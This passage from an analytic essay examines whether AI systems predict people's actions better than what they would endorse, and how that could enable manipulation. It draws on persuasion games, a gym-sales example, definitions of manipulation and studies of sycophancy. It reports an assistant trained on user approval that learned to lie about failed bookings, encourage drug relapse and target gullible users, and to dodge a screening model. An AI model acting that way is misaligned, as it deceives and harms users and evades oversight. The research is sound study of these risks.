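Part of this inconsistency may come from the wording. In the prompts printed with the 2025 version, the fruit question is which container John *would* take fruit from, and the film question is which screening Alex *should* go to. A sensible answer to the film question might use the films' true genres, which the prompt supplies, even if Alex is mistaken about them. In the film story, GPT-4o's second-closest match was with a set of rules that leaves out the character's beliefs, as we would expect if it sometimes gave advice instead of predicting. Waiting for a film is also a different kind of burden from walking across a room, and people too might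 treat the two differently.

Muchovej and colleagues tested only a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and they were guessing that other models would fail too. Still, their results show that a model can predict actions sensibly but explain them in ways that don't fit those predictions. Training that improved such a model's predictions would not necessarily make it better at inferring what people want.

### Finding out what someone wants

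In these tests, the model receives all the relevant information. Moore and colleagues created the game MindGames to test whether a model can find out what someone believes and wants, and use it to persuade them. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, such as policies on AI, each of which affects three things the target may like, dislike or be indifferent to. The persuader is told all nine effects and tries to get the target to choose a particular proposal. The target is a simple program that is given only some of the effects and always picks the proposal that best fits its assigned values and current information. It answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing.

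Suppose the persuader wants A and the target currently prefers C. The target likes fast development, safety and public trust. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. If it also reveals that B speeds up development and increases trust, the target will choose B. The persuader therefore has to learn what the target knows and values before deciding what to reveal.

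Of the nine facts, two are necessary for winning and two others would ruin the attempt. A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability:

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then including both necessary ones. The result is highest, at about 7.5% (0.22 × 0.34), when *n* is 6.

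When the persuader could see the target's values and knowledge, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22% of theirs. When that information was hidden, people won 29% and beat o1-preview by 11 percentage points. The model seldom asked the target everything it needed to know, and its first message revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. When a changed format made it choose between asking and revealing on each turn, o1-preview won 80% of 20 games with the information hidden. It seems to have been able to use the answers once the format prompted it to ask.

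Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with OpenAI's later model o3 in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. o3 won 65% of the games when the information was visible and 6% when it was not. They then replaced the program with people, who either played a role with assigned values or used their own.

| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, visible | People, visible |
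|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against human targets, o3's advantage was statistically significant only when it could see their values and knowledge, and the 94% comes from only 18 games. But even without that information, o3 did far better against people than against the program, though it asked less than one question per game on average. The program would rarely have changed its choice in these conversations. People may have volunteered useful information or given the persuader the benefit of the doubt when two options looked equal, and some may have changed their minds about what mattered. So o3 could influence people's choices without first learning much about what they wanted.

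MindGames also bears on endorsement because Moore and colleagues designed every game so that a fully informed target would reject the persuader's proposal. To win, the persuader must lead the target, which is a program, to a choice it would not make if it knew everything. A persuader that reveals all the facts loses, but the target gets the proposal that suits it best. A high score therefore shows skill at using someone's beliefs and desires, while a low score can come from incompetence or from telling the target too much, which in this game is more helpful.

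### Acting on a correct prediction

A model that correctly predicts what someone will do may not adapt its own behaviour to that prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict another's behaviour *literal* theory of mind and the ability to adapt to it *functional* theory of mind. Psychologists can test people by asking questions because we normally assume that a person who can predict behaviour will also adapt to it. Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for language models, and that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are therefore misleading.

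Their main example is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who plays the same move 100 times. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which here means how many points a player falls short of the best possible score. Someone who plays at random scores 0 on average, so their average regret is 1 per round.

In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always played rock, Llama-2 70B predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves correctly but still had a regret of 0.97 per round. Its regret would have been 0.05 if it had played the winning reply to each prediction. It seems to have played the three moves about equally often, which is the textbook strategy against an unknown opponent but a poor one here. Llama-3 70B, a newer model, still had a regret of 0.24 when it was told what the opponent was about to play, compared with 0.08 for a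 simple program that learned the game by trial and error.

Conversely, a model can adapt well to an opponent whose moves it predicts poorly when asked. A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.07, although it correctly predicted just 63.7% of its opponent's moves. A model's answers to questions can therefore suggest a better or worse understanding than its actions do.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this a "knowing-doing gap", and it may be closing. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the marble task by asking models to create beliefs in other characters through action alone. To give Sally a false belief, for example, the model has to send her out of the room before moving the marble. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the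 human participants. On false beliefs, it did about as well when acting as when answering questions about the same situations. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about eight times lower when acting. All the models, like the people, found it easier to create true beliefs than false ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether good performance is enough to show theory of mind. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes between a model that gives the same answers as people and one that reaches them in the same way. Riemer and colleagues care only about what the model can do, while Muchovej and colleagues look for a single consistent account of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. A model without such an account could still have a small prediction gap, because the gap depends only on accuracy. But there would be less reason to trust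 its predictions in situations unlike those in the test.

The distinction between literal and functional theory of mind also applies to endorsement. In the earlier example of people who plan to leave their jobs and open a café, an assistant might correctly tell a researcher that these people will later wish it had questioned them about rent, but still congratulate them when they ask it for advice. The assistant would pass every question on a test that only asked for predictions.

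### Desires that nobody questions

None of these tests covers whether a person would endorse her own desires. Mary doesn't want mouldy chips, and there is no suggestion that she would feel differently after thinking about it. The prompt states which fruits Jason likes, and the opponent in rock, paper, scissors has no relevant desires. A character with false beliefs may regret what she did once she learns the facts, but no character wants something she wishes she didn't want. A model could therefore get every answer right without being able to tell which of a person's desires she would endorse.

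The experiment with people's own values comes closest, but Moore and colleagues inferred those values from a short survey. They excluded 224 of the 422 games because the target's initial choice didn't fit the survey answers. This was reasonable for their purposes, and many of the mismatches were probably mistakes, since they also excluded 182 of the 413 games in which people were assigned values. But the rule would also have removed any targets who wanted something other than what they said they wanted.

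An item that tested endorsement would need two characters who do the same thing but judge it differently, like Frankfurt's two addicts. For example, Priya checks her work email in bed most nights, and tonight her phone buzzes beside the bed. In one version, she has twice moved her charger to the kitchen and then brought it back. In the other, she kept her phone in the kitchen for a month, slept badly because she was wondering what had arrived, and decided to bring it back.

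| Question | Charger moved twice | Month without the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Does she know what the message says? | No | No |
| What will she do? | Read it | Read it |
| After weighing the arguments with time to think, would she stand by the habit? | Probably not | Probably |

A model that knew only Priya's habits could answer the first two questions but would have no basis for answering the third differently for the two Priyas. A model that had learned what people like to be seen saying would probably predict that both Priyas would disapprove of checking email in bed, and would be wrong about the second. The first question checks whether the model understands what Priya knows, since misunderstanding that could also cause wrong answers to the other questions. The story should avoid words such as "regret" and "wish", which would let a model answer the third question through reading comprehension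 alone.

Even so, the answers in the last row are only the writer's opinion, because Priya doesn't exist. A model's agreement with them shows only that it interprets clues as the writer does. A better item would describe a real participant using only what was known before she made her choice. Researchers would record what she did, give her information, opposing arguments and some time, and then ask whether she stood by her choice. Each item would take much longer to produce than one in SimpleToM, where three annotators could confirm that Mary was unaware of the mould by reading the story, because only the participant could supply the answer.

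## Why a gap would help manipulation more than alignment

A model that knew Priya would check her email, but not whether she would stand by the habit, could time a notification so that she picked up the phone. It couldn't tell whether it was doing her a favour. The general argument runs as follows:

1. To steer someone towards an act, a system needs to forecast how likely she is to do it after each message it could send.
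2. To serve her, it needs that forecast and also a forecast of whether she would endorse what she did.
3. A system with a prediction gap forecasts what she will do better than what she would endorse.
4. Such a system is therefore better equipped to steer her than to serve her.

The third step assumes a gap that nobody has yet shown to exist. The conclusion is also about what a system can do, which may differ from what it does. But if the gap is real, a system could harm people without anyone intending it to.

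### A well-meaning system that sells too hard

Suppose a gym uses an AI system to sell annual memberships. The system can send one of three messages. The first warns that the price goes up at midnight, the second describes the facilities and the cost, and the third includes the same description along with how often the average member goes. A few months later, a researcher shows each new member the record of her visits, gives her time to think and asks whether she stands by her decision to join.

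| Message | Chance she joins | Chance she endorses joining, if she joins | Endorsed memberships | Unendorsed memberships | Endorsed memberships if the rate were always 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Facilities and cost | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Average attendance added | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

Of every 100 people who receive the deadline message, 60 join but only 24 stand by their decision. The second message persuades fewer people to join, but 36 stand by their decision, so it produces the largest number of endorsed memberships.

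The gym's owner wants members who are glad they joined, and sets the system to maximise endorsed memberships. The system predicts sales perfectly but can't distinguish the messages' endorsement rates, so it uses 0.60 for all of them. Its estimate of endorsed memberships is then highest for the deadline message, as the last column shows, so it sends that message to everyone. A system designed only to maximise sales would do the same. The choice would be the same for any shared rate above zero, because multiplying all three sales figures by that rate doesn't change their order.

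In this example, better sales forecasts reduce endorsed memberships and increase unendorsed ones. A system that could predict neither sales nor endorsement might pick a message at random, and would average 29 endorsed memberships and 16 unendorsed ones per 100 people. Once it learns to predict sales, it produces 24 endorsed and 36 unendorsed.

This happens only because the message that sells best is also the one buyers endorse least. If the order of the endorsement rates were reversed, the deadline message would be the best choice and the system's ignorance would do no harm. Most purchases may be like that, as milk was for the smart pantry. The system also doesn't need to know the endorsement rates exactly. If its estimates moved from 0.60 to 0.50, 0.70 and 0.75, halfway to the true rates, it would expect 0.30, 0.315 and 0.225 endorsed memberships and choose the second message. So a prediction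 gap does harm when it changes which option looks best, and even a fairly large gap might not change that.

### What counts as manipulation

Whether the owner's system is manipulative depends on the definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the existing definitions and found they rely on four concepts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

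A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward during training. Both the owner's system and one designed only to maximise sales have an incentive to get people to join. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Both systems plan to increase memberships, but neither intends anyone to regret joining.

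Whether the owner's system is manipulative therefore depends on what kind of intent a definition requires. Daniel Susser and his colleagues define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. The owner's system probably doesn't qualify, because it has no information that the deadline exploits a weakness. It fits Marcia Baron's definition much better, which requires only that the manipulator intends to achieve an aim and is reckless about how. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could infer an AI system's intention from its designers' aims, or rely on the foreseeable effects, as they do in negligence cases. A gym could then be responsible for the result if it never checked whether its members were glad they had joined.

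Covertness, the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to influence her, helps to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion, but it can't be the only difference. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) point out in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that a guilt trip can be manipulative even though it is often quite open. The gym's deadline is also visible.

Harm is also an imperfect test. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the default on organ donation forms can greatly increase registrations because people tend to leave it alone. The result may be good, but the method takes advantage of inertia. Researchers measuring harm also have to choose a baseline. Comparing people with how they were beforehand would make every change suspect, including what they learn from the news, so some try to estimate how people would have changed without the system.

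Most of these cases fit a working definition of manipulation as influence that gets around a person's judgment, so that they would object if they understood it. This definition depends on whether the person would endorse the *influence*, which can differ from whether they endorse the outcome. Someone might love the gym and still be angry to learn that the deadline was fake. Another person might join after reading an honest description and later regret it, without thinking that anyone had manipulated her. The table shows only whether people endorse the outcome, so it can't identify manipulation by itself.

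### Overriding what someone values

Armstrong and Mindermann propose a more mathematical definition in an appendix to the paper that proved behaviour alone can't reveal values. They wanted to distinguish informative advertisements from manipulative ones, which might persuade people to buy a product and so lead a system to conclude that they like it. By their definition, an AI system *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret. Regret is the value of the best action the system could have taken minus the value of the one it took, both measured by her own reward function.

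Suppose an endorsed membership is worth 1 to a customer and everything else is worth 0, and that nobody joins without a message. The second message is the best option, with a value of 0.36, so it has no regret. The deadline message has a regret of 0.12 and sending nothing has a regret of 0.36, so on this measure sending nothing overrides the customer's values more than the deadline message does. If an unendorsed membership is worth −1, the deadline message becomes the worst option, with a regret of 0.39, but sending nothing still has a regret of 0.27. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise this problem. Their definition has no natural default, so a system that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding her.

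The appendix also shows why a system might override someone even if it had an accurate model of her values. If she isn't fully rational, the system can get her more of what she values by controlling her behaviour. For example, if a pantry's owner wanted only a few small bags of Doritos, the pantry would score higher by making her stick to that than by letting her slip. Most people would say this leaves out self-determination, which Armstrong and Mindermann note their mathematics does not yet include.

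Even if she is fully rational, the system might gain by giving her new desires that are easier to satisfy. Let *ε* be the probability it assigns to the new desires being her real ones. It expects changing her to be worth:

*ε* × (value by the new desires) + (1 − *ε*) × (value by the old desires)

For example, suppose a person can score 0.60 by her old desires if the system leaves her alone. If the system changes her desires, her new behaviour would score 1 by the new desires and 0.595 by the old ones. With a weight *ε* of 2% on the new desires, changing her is worth 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.595, or about 0.603, so the system would change her desires for a gain of 0.003. Closing the prediction gap would therefore not be enough to prevent manipulation. Developers would also have to limit how a system may pursue what people value.

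### The case against building models of people

If a partial model of people is dangerous, developers could build systems that know as little about people as possible. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argued that this approach deserved more research. They distinguish people's actual preferences, meaning what people want upon reflection, from the procedures we use to evaluate those preferences, such as asking people whether they approve of something after limited time to consider it. They use "human models" to mean models of these procedures, such as a reward model trained on quick ratings.

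In one thought experiment, an advanced AI system designs a city's public transport. Its plan looks good and comes with supporting arguments and statistics. If the system knows a lot about transport and nothing about the people judging the plan, the fact that the plan looks good is useful evidence that it is good. If the system has also learned what those people approve of, the plan's appearance is weaker evidence.

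A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose one plan in ten is good, and 90% of good plans look good. If 10% of bad plans also look good, then half of the plans that look good are good. If the system has learned enough about its judges to make 50% of bad plans look good, that share falls to one in six. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past papers instead of the subject. Her score becomes a worse guide to what she knows as it rises.

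The comparison also helps explain why people might not endorse the message that sells best. If the gym's system tries three messages, the winner may simply be the clearest description of the gym, but if it tries ten thousand, the winner is more likely to succeed for reasons that have little to do with whether the gym suits the customer.

Kumar and Garrabrant's other concern is that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". A small change could turn a system that can predict people's mistakes into one that exploits them, and a programmer could make that change by accident. If a bug reversed a system's goal, it would be better if the original goal had been to solve puzzles than to satisfy human preferences.

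Kumar and Garrabrant also explain why models of people are hard to avoid. It is difficult to specify a useful task without referring to what people want, and even a transport plan has to take passengers into account. A system can also learn about the people who supervise it. And AI trained on human-generated text is likely to develop models of people by default, so avoiding them is largely no longer an option for today's language models. They conclude that developers should either model people very well or not at all. A system with a prediction gap would fall between these options, with a good model of what people do and a poor one of what they want on reflection.

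### Knowledge that helps both sides

Good forecasts of behaviour can help people. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics, for example, needs to guess whether the patient will stop taking them once she feels better. But in the gym example, at least, it is much safer to lack forecasts of what people will do than forecasts of what they would endorse. A system that used the endorsement rates but treated every message as equally likely to sell would send the third message, because buyers endorse it most. It would produce 27 endorsed memberships per 100 people, nine fewer than the best choice, but only three unendorsed ones, compared with 36 for the system that used only sales rates.

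Knowing what people value can also help someone exploit them. A guilt trip works only on a person who cares about what she is supposed to feel guilty about. In the MindGames experiments, o3 won far more often when it could see people's values and what they knew, even though a fully informed person would have rejected the proposal it was promoting. That information seems to have helped the model lead people away from the choice that best fit their values.

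Kumar and Garrabrant describe another way to exploit values. If an AI system accurately represents the things people care about and tries to protect them, others can influence the system by threatening those things.

Better predictions of endorsement would therefore reduce harm from ignorance but could increase harm from malice. The balance depends partly on whether the seller profits from sales that customers regret. If the gym had to refund everyone who regretted joining, it would keep only the endorsed memberships, so even a selfish owner would want to know the endorsement rates and would choose the second message. Without refunds, a selfish owner has no reason to use the rates to help customers, and might use them to find people who are unlikely to complain.

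Being able to manipulate people is also different from tending to do so. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system may have an incentive to influence people but not act on it, because it lacks the data, training or capacity. It also needs enough opportunities. A recommender system can't get someone addicted with one video, but a system that plans over many steps could try. Some systems only make forecasts, and nobody uses those forecasts to choose messages.

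This is a good objection to the claim that a prediction gap makes a system manipulative, but it doesn't affect the gym example, where the system chooses the deadline message without any goal of exploiting anyone. Carroll and colleagues also describe how systems could learn to manipulate people without their designers wanting it. Language models imitate text that contains manipulation, and a system that learns from clicks or approval may learn to manipulate people because doing so earns more of them. For example, it might recommend a long video series because people who have watched several episodes feel they have invested too much to stop. How often this happens in practice has to be judged from the evidence on systems that developers have optimised for immediate approval.

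### Asking, holding back and following rules

A system that doesn't know what people would endorse could ask them. If the gym asked 25 people who bought after each message whether they stood by their decision, it would choose the second message based on their answers more than nine times out of ten. But it would first have to sell some memberships with the deadline message and wait a few months. The buyers would also have to think before they answered, or the gym would learn only their stated preferences.

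Uncertainty alone won't make a system ask people what they endorse. If its goal is to maximise the expected number of endorsed memberships, it will treat an endorsement rate of exactly 0.60 the same as one that could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.90 and averages 0.60. Its designers have to give it the option of finding out more and make it account for the value of the answer. Its estimates also have to reflect how uncertain it is. A model that assumes people endorse whatever they choose would be confident and wrong on conflict items, so it would not ask about the cases where asking would help most.

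Designers could instead make the system more cautious by counting unendorsed memberships as losses. With an assumed endorsement rate of 0.60, every 100 memberships bring 60 gains and 40 losses, so the system will stop sending messages if each loss counts for more than 1.5 gains. That protects people from the deadline message, but it also blocks the third message, which brings 27 gains and three losses per 100 people. If each loss counts for two gains, the third message is still worth sending, and a system with data on endorsement rates would send it. The cautious system would leave those 27 people without a membership they would have been glad to have.

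Fixed rules are probably the best reply to the argument's second step. A developer could forbid false deadlines and other pressure tactics. If the gym's price wasn't going up at midnight, the rule would block the first message. So a system can avoid some kinds of manipulation while knowing little about what people would endorse. The rule would be less useful if the deadline were real, or if the system found a tactic that nobody had thought to forbid. It also wouldn't help the system choose between the second message and the third.

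### Developers' written standards

Some developers already tell their models to consider what users would endorse. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It says that acceptable forms of reliance on Claude "are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, Claude can write code for a user who doesn't want to learn programming, but the situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve her own skills.

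This standard is close to a considered judgment, but Claude has to apply it during a conversation, usually without any record of the user's considered judgments. In the coding example, Claude relies on a preference the user has stated. That is reasonable evidence, but it may not be enough for a user who has never mentioned improving her skills but would be sorry to lose them if she thought about it.

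Askell and colleagues define manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". As a practical test, they treat it as a red flag if Claude is influencing someone in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable telling her about, or that it expects would upset her if she found out. To apply the second part, Claude has to predict what she would object to. A model with a prediction gap could miss the red flag because it wrongly expected her not to mind. The first part depends less on predicting her reaction, so it might still work.

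The constitution also has safeguards that don't require such a forecast. It prohibits Claude from persuading people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. It tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as they intend, so the document is evidence of Anthropic's aims but doesn't show whether Claude can predict what people would endorse.

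OpenAI puts more weight on instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. The models should follow a chain of command of the company's rules and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI justifies this by appealing to human autonomy and intellectual freedom. A model that follows instructions doesn't have to guess what users would endorse, but it can repeat the mistake of the agent that booked the cheapest flight with the very long layover.

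In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised these rules around five values, including human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Meeting this aim requires less prediction than meeting Anthropic's standard for reliance. For example, the gym's system could tell people how often the average member visits, without predicting what any of them would decide.

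The update also describes how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. These records mostly show what users have said and done. An assistant might remember two years of the pantry owner's snack orders and one remark about eating healthily, but would still have to work out how much weight she would want it to give each.

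## What happened when systems were optimised for immediate approval

The gym's system had a good goal but lacked the knowledge to reach it. Many real systems have a cruder goal, such as getting a click or a thumbs up, and aren't required to predict what people would endorse. If such a system leaves people worse off, the cause could be a prediction gap or just the goal itself. Most studies of these systems have measured their effects on people but not what the systems could predict.

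### Recommending articles and ranking tweets

An experiment with news articles is the clearest exception. Khambatta and colleagues used 898 people's "actual" and "ideal" ratings of articles to train models that predict each kind of preference. In the main study, 6,488 new participants said how likely they were to read or save 42 articles. Each was then recommended one of ten other articles. Some got the article the models predicted they would actually want most, others got the one the models predicted they would ideally want most, and a control group got a random one.

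The models often chose the same article for both purposes, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the choices differed. The figures are average ratings on a seven-point scale, except in the first and last rows.

| | Tuned to actual preferences | Tuned to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
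| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article, including those who had chosen not to, so the later ratings don't come only from people who wanted to read it.

The models predicted actual and ideal preferences about equally well, so a prediction gap does not explain these results. Their typical error on the 100-point scale was 29.9 points for actual preferences and 29.5 for ideal ones. Without repeat ratings, we can't adjust these errors for how consistent people were. In the training data, when the two recommendations differed, switching to the one based on ideal preferences lowered people's actual preference for the article by 4.4 points and raised their ideal preference by 14.8. The models predicted fairly well what people ideally wanted to read, but the version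 tuned to actual preferences didn't use that information.

People's ideals also seem to be more alike than their actual preferences. Personalised recommendations raised actual preference ratings by 6.6 points compared with recommending the same top-rated article to everyone, but raised ideal ratings by only 3.2. A system may therefore need to know less about a person to serve their ideals than to serve their actual preferences.

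The experiment provides only limited evidence about what people would endorse. The version tuned to ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the version tuned to actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, and people may feel they ought to say the finance tips did them more good. They also gave their ratings straight after reading, before they could find out whether the tips were useful. The version tuned to actual preferences did worse than the ideal version, but it still beat random recommendations on every measure.

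Large platforms usually rank posts by predicted engagement and don't ask for ratings. Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's algorithm in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). The algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Users then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

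Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted its political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger (a difference of 0.75) and were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 each). In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with tweets in chronological order.

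The algorithm increased engagement but did little for users' stated preferences, which is unsurprising since it was built to predict engagement. Nobody tried to predict the users' ratings, so the audit can't show whether ratings would have been harder to predict than clicks.

Milli and colleagues also used each user's own ratings to re-rank the roughly twenty tweets collected for that user. The new timelines were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. This is nearly the opposite of the Facebook audit, in which ranking by users' ratings would have reduced favouritism towards their own racial or religious group.

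Someone who prefers not to see her opponents' tweets might still prefer that after thinking about it. But voters at America in One Room became more willing to say that their opponents had good reasons after meeting some of them, which suggests she might change her mind. Her preference could also reflect the small pool of tweets. Half of them came from the engagement algorithm, and the pool may have included few civil tweets from opponents.

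### Training assistants on users' ratings

Training an assistant on approval can change what it says, because it writes its own replies, whereas a recommender chooses among things that other people have made. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the assistant to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

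| Situation | What tended to earn approval | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something destructive, such as return to drugs | Support for the plan | Encourage it |
| A booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Appearing to have no problem | Lie that the booking went through, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant first experience | Leave out the drawbacks |
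| A user asks a question that reveals her politics | Agreement | Agree, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Real users wouldn't all reward encouragement, so for the first situation the researchers also tried making most simulated users independent-minded and only a few easily led. Even when just 2% were easily led, the assistant learned to identify them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the background information didn't describe anyone as gullible.

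The assistant still advised most users well, so training hadn't removed its ability to give good advice. It had learned when good advice would lose it approval. The failure looks more like the result of a bad training target than an inability to predict what users would later endorse, although Williams and colleagues never asked the model to make that prediction.

The model's written reasoning may be evidence that it predicted what people would do better than what they would endorse. When Williams and colleagues let it reason before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. If that reasoning shows how the model reached its reply, then training had worsened its forecasts of what people would endorse, which would be expected to widen the gap. But the model may have rationalised a reply that training had already made likely, in which case those forecasts could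 have been as accurate as before. The researchers warn that such reasoning can be a poor guide to how a model works.

Their attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. In one attempt, a second model screened out harmful conversations before each round of training. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the screening model was less likely to catch. The harmful behaviour changed little even when ordinary safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original.

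The researchers invented the users in these experiments and instructed some of them to reward bad replies. The results therefore show what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how often real people give them.

Real users received a flattering assistant in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. (*Sycophancy* is the usual term for a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users.)

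The update combined several changes, including changes to memory and fresher training data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

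OpenAI's update to GPT-4o had done well in a trial with a small number of users. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and went ahead because the trial users liked the update. This is good evidence that immediate approval was a poor basis for the decision, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o was bad at predicting what people would endorse, because OpenAI reported no test of that. We also don't know whether the trial users who liked the update later changed their minds, or whether most of the objectors were other people.

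### Effects of flattering advice

Flattery would matter less if people discounted it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether flattery from AI changes how people see their own quarrels, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first compared advice from 11 models with advice from humans, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often (figure from the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). One user asked whether it had been all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. According to The Decoder, the most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up.

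In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong. They read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the commenters. In another, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to flatter them or not. The table shows how many points higher or lower people's answers were with flattery, on a seven-point scale.

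| | Imagined dispute | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on such ratings would therefore probably make it more flattering, though Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

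These experiments compared flattery with less supportive advice but had no group that received no advice, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from the other replies making them more willing to apologise. Nobody asked the participants weeks later whether they were glad they had, or hadn't, made up with the other person. Many users who really were at fault would plausibly come to wish they had apologised. But flattery could also change how they later judge the quarrel. Someone who has become convinced that she was right may never regret not apologising, so a model that predicted her later approval perfectly could still learn to flatter her.

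An outside rater might not notice the problem either. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once in its default style, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both personas offered more comfort than the default, but the friend agreed more with the writer's view of who or what was to blame, while the therapist agreed less and offered more new ways of looking at the situation.

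Ordinary raters found the three styles about equally helpful. They noticed only 60% of the cases in which two clinically trained raters both saw the model agreeing with the writer's interpretation. A developer relying on ratings like these would have little reason to prefer the therapist's replies to the friend's, or the reverse. So raters don't always favour agreement, though they may favour it more when they are part of the quarrel themselves, as in Cheng and colleagues' second experiment.

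### Ratings and regret in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful patterns in how people use Claude. Using a privacy-preserving tool, they had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The models checked for three kinds of risk: that a conversation could give the user false beliefs, that the user was leaving moral judgments to Claude, and that the user was letting Claude make or carry out decisions that depended on the user's own values. In a severe case of the first, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government was plotting against them. In a severe case of the third, a user might repeatedly send a partner Claude's messages unchanged.

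Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But moderate or severe risks of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those on software development.

The researchers then studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated over about a year. Those with a moderate or severe risk received a *higher* share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of risk. What happened when the risk seemed to have become real depended on the kind of harm:

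- When users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them, their ratings were still above average. Most expressed continued belief, and no regret.
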